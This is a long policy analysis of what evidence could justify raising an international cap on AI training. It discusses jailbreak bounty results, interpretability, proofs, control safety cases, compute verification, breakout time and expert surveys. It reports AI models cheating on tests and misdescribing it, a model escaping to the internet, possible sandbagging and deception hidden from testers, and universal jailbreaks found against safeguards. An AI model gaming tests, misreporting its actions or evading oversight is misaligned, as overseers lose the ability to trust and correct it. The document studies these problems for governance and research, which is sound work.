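In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get a version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's online summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

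The two results are compatible. By the 3/n formula, finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours rules out only rates above one per 1,000 hours, and one in 3,700 hours is well below that. The conditions also differed. An automatic grader told the public attackers immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although a company could normally respond to attacks as it noticed them.

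Finke lists trials like this among the possible conditions for relaxing the limits, but notes that 3,000 hours is less than the exposure a model gets once the public can use it. If attackers spent 100,000 hours on a system that yields one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, they would find about 27, and one would be enough because they can share it.

### Better defences and cheaper attacks

Later systems were stronger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as a high-risk breach if it drew substantial answers to more than five of eight questions.

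| System | High-risk breaches | Attack queries | Breaches per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| A classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| A cheaper two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The breach rate halved, but the numbers are small. If the first two systems were equally strong, the newer one would still look at least this much better by chance about a quarter of the time. Attackers also refine one idea over many queries, so the queries are not independent.

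In over 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, no one found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. Alone, this is weaker evidence than the 2025 trial, because it rules out only a rate above about one success per 570 hours. The improvement in practicality is more certain. The final system refused 0.05% of ordinary requests, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version, and used far less computing power. Expert attackers outside the paid programme broke the two-stage version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

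The UK's AI Security Institute has had similar results with models from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's staff, who share their results with the companies, had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested by May 2026. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

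Greater capability does not by itself give a model better defences. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, found that a model's scores on capability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. The models that resisted well did so because their developers spent money on safeguards.

FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field cost $58. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. That expense would not stop a determined group,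 and FAR.AI warns that skilled attackers would do better than its tools.

An agreement could make this kind of measurement a condition for raising its cap. For example, the cap might rise only if independent experts needed more than a set number of hours, or dollars, to break the safeguards on each model trained near the current cap. Every model would have to pass, because an attacker will use the weakest one available. Testers would also have to repeat the work regularly, since new attack methods can make old results worthless. Even perfect results would cover only misuse, because a classifier that blocks questions about weapons gives no evidence about whether the model itself would act against its users.

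### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model works internally, which might reveal dangers that outside tests don't trigger. If they could list all the concepts a model uses (its features) and show how these produce its outputs, they could look for dangerous reasoning directly. One of Finke's candidate conditions is that developers do this for a model above a set level of capability.

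Individual neurons long seemed to mix unrelated concepts, so researchers trained smaller AI systems to find features in combinations of neurons instead. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat," while neurons 1 and 3 mean "chair." The early results were exciting, but different teams' lists of features for the same model did not match, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list. More fundamentally, a list of features can describe a model completely only if every basic element of the model's computation represents something people can interpret, and *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives reasons to think that some elements may not.

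In 2026 researchers returned to studying single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described about as compactly with single neurons as with combinations of neurons. In October Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that most neurons have a function people can understand and that researchers had given up on them too soon. Cammarata's 2023 project could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In a newer model, Qwen3-32B, the estimate is about 90%, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. This estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and Cammarata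 calls it preliminary (IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*).

Some OpenAI employees called the work historic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but thought Cammarata had defined "a single meaning" too loosely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, adds that the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like.

Even on the most generous reading, this is far from a complete list. In a model with a million neurons, the unexplained 2% would be 40,000 responses. Because of the sampling limit described earlier, even if Cammarata had explained all 500 neurons in the GPT-2 XL sample, up to 0.6% of the model's 307,200 neurons, or about 1,800, could still have been impossible to interpret. Nanda's main objection is that explaining each neuron may miss what neurons do together. A neuron that detects pointed objects might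 contribute to a harmful plan when it fires alongside another that seems equally harmless.

For now, interpretability is better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. If researchers found a model reasoning about how to deceive testers, the parties would have a good reason to keep the cap, but they would learn little from a search that found no such reasoning unless they also knew how much of the model the researchers had understood.

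### Mathematical guarantees

A proof would avoid the limits of sampling because it covers every case its assumptions allow. Finke takes a 2023 agenda by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro as representative of this approach. Researchers would use interpretability to extract the algorithm a neural network has learned, write the safety requirements in a formal language, and prove that the algorithm meets them. The program would come with its proof, so a computer could check the proof before running the program. The proof might rule out harmful output entirely or set an upper limit on its probability.

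David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework in 2024. It needs a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's actions satisfy the specification in that world.

AI has made computer-checked proofs much easier to write. According to Anthropic, Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It used Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts only valid steps, so people do not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. This is a great advantage if they suspect that AI of having its own aims. Proofs about software may now be practical where they once looked too laborious.

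The effort of writing proofs was only part of the difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians agree on what it means, but nobody has a comparable statement of "this system will not help to cause a catastrophe." Such a statement would have to describe people, laboratories and governments as well as the program. A perfect proof about a poor model of the world gives false confidence. Tegmark and Omohundro's agenda also depends on first extracting the algorithm, so it is limited by the gaps in interpretability. Finke reports that many AI developers treat provably safe AI as intractable.

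Proofs look more promising for the software around a model than for the model itself, because "no message leaves this machine" is much easier to specify than "no harm." In September 2026 an OpenAI model reached the internet through a gap in network settings. An agreement could require proof that test systems are isolated long before anyone could prove anything important about the models inside them.

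### Putting the evidence into a safety case

None of this evidence is sufficient alone, so developers would have to combine several kinds in a safety case. They could mainly argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try.

For weak systems, the easiest safety argument is that they cannot cause serious harm, but developers lose this argument as systems improve. They can also argue that their safeguards would prevent harm, which does not require knowing the system's goals. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by researchers at the AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, outlines this argument for an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak sensitive data. Testers build versions of the agent that try to leak data, and the developer measures how often the safeguards catch them. The argument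 depends on the testers making these versions as good at leaking data as the agent could be, on the safeguards working as well in real use as in the test, and on a cautious estimate of the remaining risk.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which weakens this argument just as developers are starting to rely on it.

The hardest argument to make is that a system would not try to cause harm. In another set of tests by the institute, all five frontier models took banned shortcuts, and when the testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time (The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Breaking the rules of a test is far less serious than attempting a catastrophe, but a developer arguing that a model can be trusted would have to explain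 this behaviour, and could not rely on the model's own account of it.

### Why a more capable system may behave differently

All these tests use existing systems, but the parties to an agreement would be deciding whether to allow stronger ones, and thirty thousand trials of one system without a failure do not put an upper limit on its successor's failure rate.

Some safeguards work only because a system cannot find a way around them, and a more capable system may find one. It may also be better at recognising when it is being watched, so a fall in measured deception could mean that the newer model is more honest or that it hides its deception better. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where people could not recover from a failure. If so, tests at safe levels of capability will not reveal those problems.

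The opposing view is that most changes come gradually. If each step up in compute is small, new problems should first appear in a mild form, while the system is still weak enough to contain. The institute's jailbreak results give this view some support, because testers could track how safeguards improved from model to model. The results on shortcuts also support it, because testers caught the behaviour in models that did little to hide it. Neither finding rules out a sudden change later. If the parties raise the cap at all, small steps are better than large ones, because a forecast is more reliable for a model trained with twice the compute than for one trained with a hundred times as much.

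### Whether a halt would slow the research needed to end it

A halt on building stronger systems also keeps researchers from testing them, so the parties might wait for evidence that nobody can produce until the halt ends.

Much of the research could continue, because the proposed caps apply to training and not to running an existing model, even thousands of times, for tests. Paid attackers could keep attacking existing models, and mathematicians could keep writing proofs. Cammarata's reassessment of neurons drew heavily on old models, including GPT-2 XL and an early image-recognition system, which suggests that researchers still had much to learn from them. But Cammarata also relied on modern AI tools that would not exist if a halt had been imposed in 2023.

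Critics of a halt argue that safety research needs more than time. It also benefits from more capable AI assistants, more realistic systems to study, money, and talented people. Companies might spend less on safety if they had no new models to sell. These critics therefore prefer a supervised build-up, though several admit that it may not work. In that case they would stop and turn to slower approaches, such as finding ways to enhance human intelligence.

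There is some evidence that AI can do useful safety research. Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public tests for ten categories of alignment failure, and Claude found fixes in all ten without making the models less capable. These problems were already known and had existing tests, though, and better test scores may not carry over to situations the tests leave out.

Supporters of a halt reply that an AI able to solve the hard parts of alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. This objection is strongest where people cannot check the answer. A computer can check a proof, and paid attackers can test a new defence, even if an untrusted AI produced them. But if an AI produced a long argument that its successor had no hidden aims, the people reading it might be unable to find a deliberate mistake.

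Supporters of a halt also reply that it could allow exceptions. A team that needed a large training run for a safety experiment could apply to the agreement's governing body, which would provide the computing power if an independent panel confirmed that no smaller experiment would do. Critics want the whole regime built around supplying such research, and worry that anything treated as an exception will arrive late or not at all. Even with better procedures, studying how a much stronger system behaves requires someone to build it, so the experiment carries some of the danger that the halt is meant to prevent. It would make sense to approve experiments with existing models almost automatically and save close scrutiny for runs that create a more capable system.

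The dispute is about how much faster safety research would go with stronger systems and how much danger those systems would add each year. In Binder's model, the best achievable chance of humanity's long-run survival depends only on the yearly risk of extinction divided by the pace of research. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and a supervised build-up would make safety research four times as fast as it would be under a halt. The build-up could then raise the total risk to 0.4% a year, adding 0.3 percentage points, and still do as well as the halt. If research went only twice as fast, the build-up could add no more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody has measured the speed-up or the danger. The parties could learn something about both by raising the cap modestly once and comparing the safety research done with the new systems against how well people kept them under control.

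## Whether rival states could check the evidence and undo a mistake

Even a careful trial of a higher cap would do little to resolve disagreement between the United States and China if one of them ran it and the other doubted the results. Each government would want to know that its rival had obeyed the limits, which inspectors can check by counting chips and monitoring their use. Each would also want to know that the evidence of safety was sound, which is harder to check because it means trusting test results on a model that another state owns and wants to keep secret.

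### Counting chips and watching what they do

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to detect any removals. Future chips could report their own location, which would make these visits unnecessary, but only if nobody could extract the secret key that proves a chip's identity.

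Data centre operators would then declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would check the declarations. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, then check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a large training run. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. Such a group could send out a chatbot's answers but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

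*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, so that anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all of them. The table gives the status of each layer in late 2026.

| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects and false records | Usable now, but depends on how loyal the staff are |
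| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Usable now, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and chip purchases | In use, but other states can't easily confirm the findings |
| Sensors for power and other signals | Whether a chip's activity fits the declared work | Small trials |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or leaving the site | Pilots under way |
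| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip ran | On sale in basic form, but probably not secure against a major power |

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A run at the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1,000 H100s for 23 days, so enforcing a cap that low would require checks that can detect smaller projects. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate allows for rapid improvement in algorithms and for developers who spread one training run across many small sites.

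In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but found no evidence that software could recognise training that an operator was trying to disguise. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using readings that chips already produce, such as power draw and temperature. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised work. The method also needs hardware that stops the operator from faking the readings.

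Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to one chip's power cable, recorded the chip's permitted work, and used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught every episode of training hidden among permitted work, without needing examples of cheating beforehand. But an operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recordings can leave the monitor unable to detect training, without setting off any alarms. Inspectors could check for this by testing the monitor on known training, but Kimpson found that it could pass this test and still miss disguised training.

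False alarms may be as much of a problem. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), five kinds of work that only imitated the rhythm of training were all mistaken for training. A state could exploit this by causing so many false alarms that inspectors stopped following them up. Kimpson's trial used a single chip, and Rahman and Tajdari ran no more than eight together, so none of these results shows that the methods would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

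Larger pilots have begun. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a system that reruns declared work on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its failures and its successes. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping a data centre's link to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the site. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the data centre would be harder.

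### Testing a model that belongs to a rival

Baker and colleagues warn that states could verify a technical rule perfectly and still not know whether it made anyone safer. The recording method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) provides raw evidence of what a cluster did but no judgement about whether the work was acceptable.

To judge a rival's safety results, a government would need to know that the testers had the right model, that the test would not leak either side's secrets, and that it measured what it was supposed to. Scher and Thiergart regard the first two as mostly engineering problems. A secure chip can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights or software. If the model under test and the model in use produce the same hash, they are the same model. Scher and Thiergart expected this to take one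 to four years to develop.

Google DeepMind has run a trial in which outside testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Singapore's AI Safety Institute and a nonprofit called AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. An earlier attempt in 2024, by Anthropic and the UK's institute, used only public material, such as the old model GPT-2. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) found that existing methods protected testers' secrets especially badly, a problem the new trial partly addresses.

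The pilot ran on Google's own cloud, and China would be very unlikely to send secret test questions there. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers the underlying technology good enough for commercial models but doubts that it could withstand a determined attack by a great power. Harack instead proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. While a developer trained or ran a model, the developer's hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, which are codes that identify data without revealing it. The developer would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where both sides could confirm that it matched the commitments and then run tests that reported only a result.

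The governments would also need a shared set of tests. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and questions about biological weapons might help someone build one. The parties could agree openly on the topics, the method and the pass mark, and each could then write half of the questions and keep them secret. They would have to fix the method in detail, because a government that disliked a result could otherwise keep adjusting the settings until it got a better one. After national institutes tested AI agents together, the AI Security Institute reported that small changes in method can greatly change the results.

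Making the tests effective is the hardest part. A developer might deliberately make its model perform badly on a test for dangerous abilities, or the model might do so itself, and Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems. Thorough testers might want to retrain the model or examine its internals, which requires much more access than asking it questions. A rival could therefore check some kinds of evidence in a developer's safety case more easily than others.

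| Evidence | What a rival would need | Difficulty between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof about the software around a model | The proof and the software | Low, if the software is not secret |
| Trials with paid attackers | Long access to the model and its safeguards | Low for a public model, high for an unreleased one |
| Repeated tests with secret questions | Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Moderate; companies have done it on a small scale |
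| Interpretability | The weights, or a trusted place to run code on them | High |
| Evidence that a developer could contain a misbehaving model | Details of the developer's internal security | Very high, because they would help an attacker |

Even the test results could be sensitive. If an American model were very good at finding flaws in software, the United States might not want China to know how good. A neutral centre could report only a pass or a fail, but then the two governments would have little evidence to refer to when they disagreed.

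### Why a higher cap is harder to police

Under a very low cap, inspectors can treat almost any sign of large-scale training as a violation. Once the parties permit large runs, inspectors have to check whether the training they see matches what the operator declared.

Kimpson's monitor would probably struggle at a site where training is legal. It detected hidden training because its recordings of permitted work contained no training, and it began to miss hidden training once Kimpson added some to those recordings. Inspectors at such a site would have to include training in the recordings from the start. The parties could reduce the problem by confining permitted training to a few heavily monitored sites. Every other data centre would only run finished models, so a monitor there could still treat any training as suspicious.

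Better training methods also make inspection harder, because inspectors have to watch for smaller clusters. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 23 days to train on 1,000 H100s today could be trained in the same time on a cluster of only 12 four years from now. That is smaller than the sixteen-chip clusters that the MIRI draft requires a departing state to surrender. Relaxing the cap could speed up this decline, since researchers could test new methods in larger runs.

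Scher and colleagues propose a ban on research that undermines verification, and the parties would still have good reason to keep it after raising the cap. The ban would probably cover research on training a model across many distant sites. But companies want such methods for commercial reasons, so they would press for an exception.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state that abandons the limits would need to build a prohibited system. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from a nuclear bomb. A proposal that appeared online in September 2026, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi, would set AI limits in a similar way. It calls for a ceiling low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous AI, meaning a system that can improve itself without human help or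 one that would let people carry out biological attacks. The proposal argues that governments need about a year to react, and asks for more because the estimate could easily be wrong.

By this reasoning, a cap is low enough if

breakout time > time to notice a violation + time to stop it.

Better inspections shorten the time needed to detect a violation, so they could justify a higher cap even without progress in alignment research. The parties could also limit how many chips each state holds, which would lengthen the breakout time, meaning the time a state would need to train a dangerous system after breaking the agreement. If such a system took 10^27 FLOP to train, a state with 100,000 H100s running at half their theoretical speed would need about 230 days, and a state with a million would need 23. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the 230 days would fall to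 26 after two years. To keep the same margin, the parties would have to lower the cap or speed up inspections.

The rule is much harder to apply to AI than to uranium. Every kilogram of uranium takes a similar amount of work to enrich, but AI systems help to build their successors, so the final steps towards a dangerous system may be the quickest. Nobody knows how much compute such a system needs. The proposal's author believed that self-improving AI was only one or two years away at the pace of September 2026, and would consider destroying the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6. Few governments would agree to destroy them. Someone who thought the danger was decades away could use the same rule to justify a much higher cap immediately, so the parties would have to agree on a forecast before they could agree on a cap.

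### Chips that improve during a pause

Nora Belrose objects to a long pause because hardware would keep improving while AI training stood still. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use this hardware overhang to train far more powerful models, and AI might improve too quickly for anyone to control.

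PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* calls an overhang a serious concern but says there are strong arguments against one occurring. PauseAI would also pause the relevant hardware research and would not let development resume on any hardware until people knew how to build safe AI. In the meantime, it would approve some larger training runs if their safety could be assured, so that researchers could learn from them.

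Pausing chip research would be difficult, because the same advances improve phones, games and scientific computing. Waiting for evidence of safety is a better response, but the evidence would have to cover the much larger systems that new hardware would make possible. Approved training runs that grew gradually would help provide this evidence.

A cap measured in FLOP already blocks most of the overhang while it holds, because cheaper chips lower the price of a run of 10^24 FLOP but don't allow a larger one. The overhang becomes dangerous if the parties abolish the cap suddenly or one of them breaks it. After ten years of hardware progress, the 230-day run in the earlier example would take two weeks on the same budget.

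### Raising the cap in steps

Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold increase, would take the parties about six years at threefold a year, or three years at tenfold. These figures leave out better training methods, which produce more capability from each FLOP. The table assumes that methods improve threefold a year and measures effective compute, the amount that would have been needed at the start to reach the same capability.

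| How the cap changes | Years to reach 10^27 FLOP | Yearly growth in effective compute | Effective compute when the cap reaches 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised all at once | 0 | 1,000-fold immediately, then 3-fold | 1,000 times the start |
| Raised tenfold a year | 3 | 30-fold | 27,000 times the start |
| Raised threefold a year | 6.3 | 9-fold | 1 million times the start |
| Not raised | Never | 3-fold | – |

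The slower schedule reaches 10^27 FLOP with more capable models, because methods have had longer to improve. It is still more cautious, since testers have more time between one level of capability and the next. Parties that wanted effective compute to grow only threefold a year would not raise the cap at all, because better methods would already provide that growth, but they could raise it a little if a research ban slowed the improvement. Parties would therefore do better to define each step by capability and then convert it into FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also adjust the threshold by test scores, and they want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

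If each step only doubled the cap, ten steps would take it from 10^24 to about 10^27 FLOP. Over six years, each step would get about seven and a half months, in which developers would have to train a model, testers would have to examine it, and governments would have to reach a decision. The training run at the top of the range would take all of that time on 100,000 H100s, so the parties would have to use more chips, which shortens the breakout time, or allow more time for each step.

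At each step, the parties should test the forecasts as well as the new model. Before training began, developers and outside testers could register predictions of what the model could do and how often its safeguards would fail. If the model turned out much more capable than predicted, the parties would have a reason to stop, even if it had done nothing dangerous, because predictions for the next step would be unreliable too.

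The parties should also test the inspectors. With one government's consent, a team could hide a training run in a monitored data centre and see whether the inspectors found it. If they didn't, the cap should stay where it is, however well the new model behaved. The test would also show how long inspectors take to notice a violation, which the parties need to know to apply the breakout rule.

### What the parties could take back

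Raising the limit is a true trial only if the parties can reverse it. Having the increase expire unless both parties renew it would restore the old limit, but would not undo any AI development that took place under the higher one.

| What a step creates | How to reverse it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| A higher cap | Lower it, or let the increase expire | More chips and larger data centres |
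| A training run in progress | Stop it | Partly trained weights |
| A model available only through its developer's servers | Cut off access | The weights, and text that others could use to imitate the model |
| Weights at a few monitored sites | Erase them | Copies that nobody declared |
| Published or stolen weights | No reliable way | The model itself |
| Better training methods | No reliable way | The knowledge |

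A developer can withdraw a model that people use through its servers, and a government could order it to do so. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users too much. This worked because outsiders could use the model but did not have its weights.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they would fit on one portable hard drive. A state could show inspectors that it had erased a particular copy, but it could not prove that no other copy existed. If the parties discovered a danger after a developer had published a model's weights, they could ban its use, but anyone with enough chips could still run it in secret.

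The parties would therefore have to decide how to contain a new model before they trained it. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising method is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres, secure enough to stop the developer's own staff from removing them. They also discuss encrypting the weights so that only certain chips could run the model, and keeping one essential part of the computation at a central site so that a stolen copy of the rest would be useless. Both ideas need technology that nobody has yet shown to be secure against a major state.

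After training, the parties could widen access in stages, starting with the steps that are easiest to reverse. Testers at the monitored site would use the model first, then a limited group of outside users, then the public, all through the developer's servers. The developer would publish the weights last, if the parties allowed it at all, because nobody could undo that. Developers would dislike the delay, and patients and businesses would wait longer for the benefits.

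Slow release also delays the discovery of some safety problems, because they appear only when millions of people use a system. Access through servers would let the parties find many of these problems while they could still shut the model off. Shutting it off would become harder as hospitals and companies came to depend on it, so before a model's public release the parties should set the conditions for withdrawing it.

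## What experts and the public say should come first

Someone has to judge whether the evidence from tests and inspections is good enough to lift the limits. Some proposals leave that judgement to scientists and the public by making their opinion the condition for lifting them. The best known is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public support. These conditions resemble the safety guarantees and global dialogue in *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute.

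### What the statement would require

About 71,000 people had signed the call for a prohibition by July 2026. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The list shows that people across party lines share the worry. It is weak evidence of what scientists in general think, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

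The statement doesn't specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or which country's public has to be convinced. The first condition, scientific consensus, is also stricter than it may look. Experts could agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a company in a race would use it properly, and then there would be no consensus that superintelligence "will be" built safely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, told the institute that it is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. His reading is looser than the text supports, since a regulator could find the measures adequate while most scientists or voters disagreed.

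Critics of similar open letters in 2023 accused prominent signatories of trying to hold back competitors, and complained that the letters ignored harms AI was already causing (*Measuring the Machine*, 2026). The accusation of self-interest is weaker against the 2025 statement, because the signatories Hardin names are mostly scientists, clergy, former officials and celebrities. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the whole approach because he thinks the fear of an AI takeover is overblown and centralised control of AI is the biggest danger (TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). On that view, whoever certified the consensus would hold too much power.

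### How far AI researchers disagree

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the most detailed survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. The survey included several versions of the question about catastrophe, and the last three in the table went to random groups of respondents.

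| What the researchers estimated | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, once machines outperform people at every task | 5% | 38% |
| The chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |

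The second and last rows cannot both be right, because extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Mentioning control apparently led respondents to give higher estimates. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view in this survey was something like 10%, which is true only of the question that mentioned control.

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* question who received the survey and who chose to answer. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. These points are a good answer to the charge that worried researchers inflated the result, but they do not show that the 5% is accurate. Grace and colleagues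 warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from the summer of 2024. Asked to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. These results are compatible with those of Grace and colleagues, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fraud. The sample is probably less representative than Grace and colleagues', because only about 4% of the people invited responded, compared with 15% in their survey.

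The surveys include little on what researchers think would reduce the danger, though this matters more for an agreement. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority. But respondents were divided on which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 35% choosing slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. About 61% thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices, so presumably many of them would not expect an interpretability condition to be met soon.

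Newer surveys are much smaller. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it, and academics doubted explosive growth more than company researchers did. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026)). That is close to the 35% in 2023, even though AI models had broken into real companies in the meantime, but the two surveys asked different questions. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic experts about the risk of catastrophe before 2050, three mathematics professors put it between 60% and 80%,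 others called it low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

### The question nobody seems to have asked

None of these surveys, and apparently no other published survey, included a question about what evidence should end a pause. Finke suggests surveying experts in the United States and China on what they think the risks are and which methods of reducing them look most promising. Finke expects contradictory answers and no clear majority at first, but thinks views will converge as the risks become more apparent. The record so far gives little support for that, since the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. However, most of the evidence about misbehaving AI agents is newer than these estimates.

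A more useful survey would describe specific evidence and ask experts whether it would persuade them to accept a higher cap. For example, it could ask whether they would accept a tenfold higher cap if paid attackers had spent 10,000 hours failing to break a model's safeguards, or if two rival governments had both confirmed a developer's safety case. If American and Chinese experts picked the same kinds of evidence, negotiators would know where to start, even if the experts disagreed about the chance of extinction. The survey would have to explain each kind of evidence, because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the core concepts of AI safety. Those explanations could influence the answers.

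### What the public would accept

The institute released its statement with a poll of 2,000 American adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette conducted in the autumn of 2025. In the poll, 64% wanted developers either to wait for proof that people could control superhuman AI safely or never to build it at all (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the figure into 34% who would wait for confirmation of safety and 30% who would never allow it. If that 30% did not change their minds, support for lifting the prohibition could not exceed 70%, however good the evidence.

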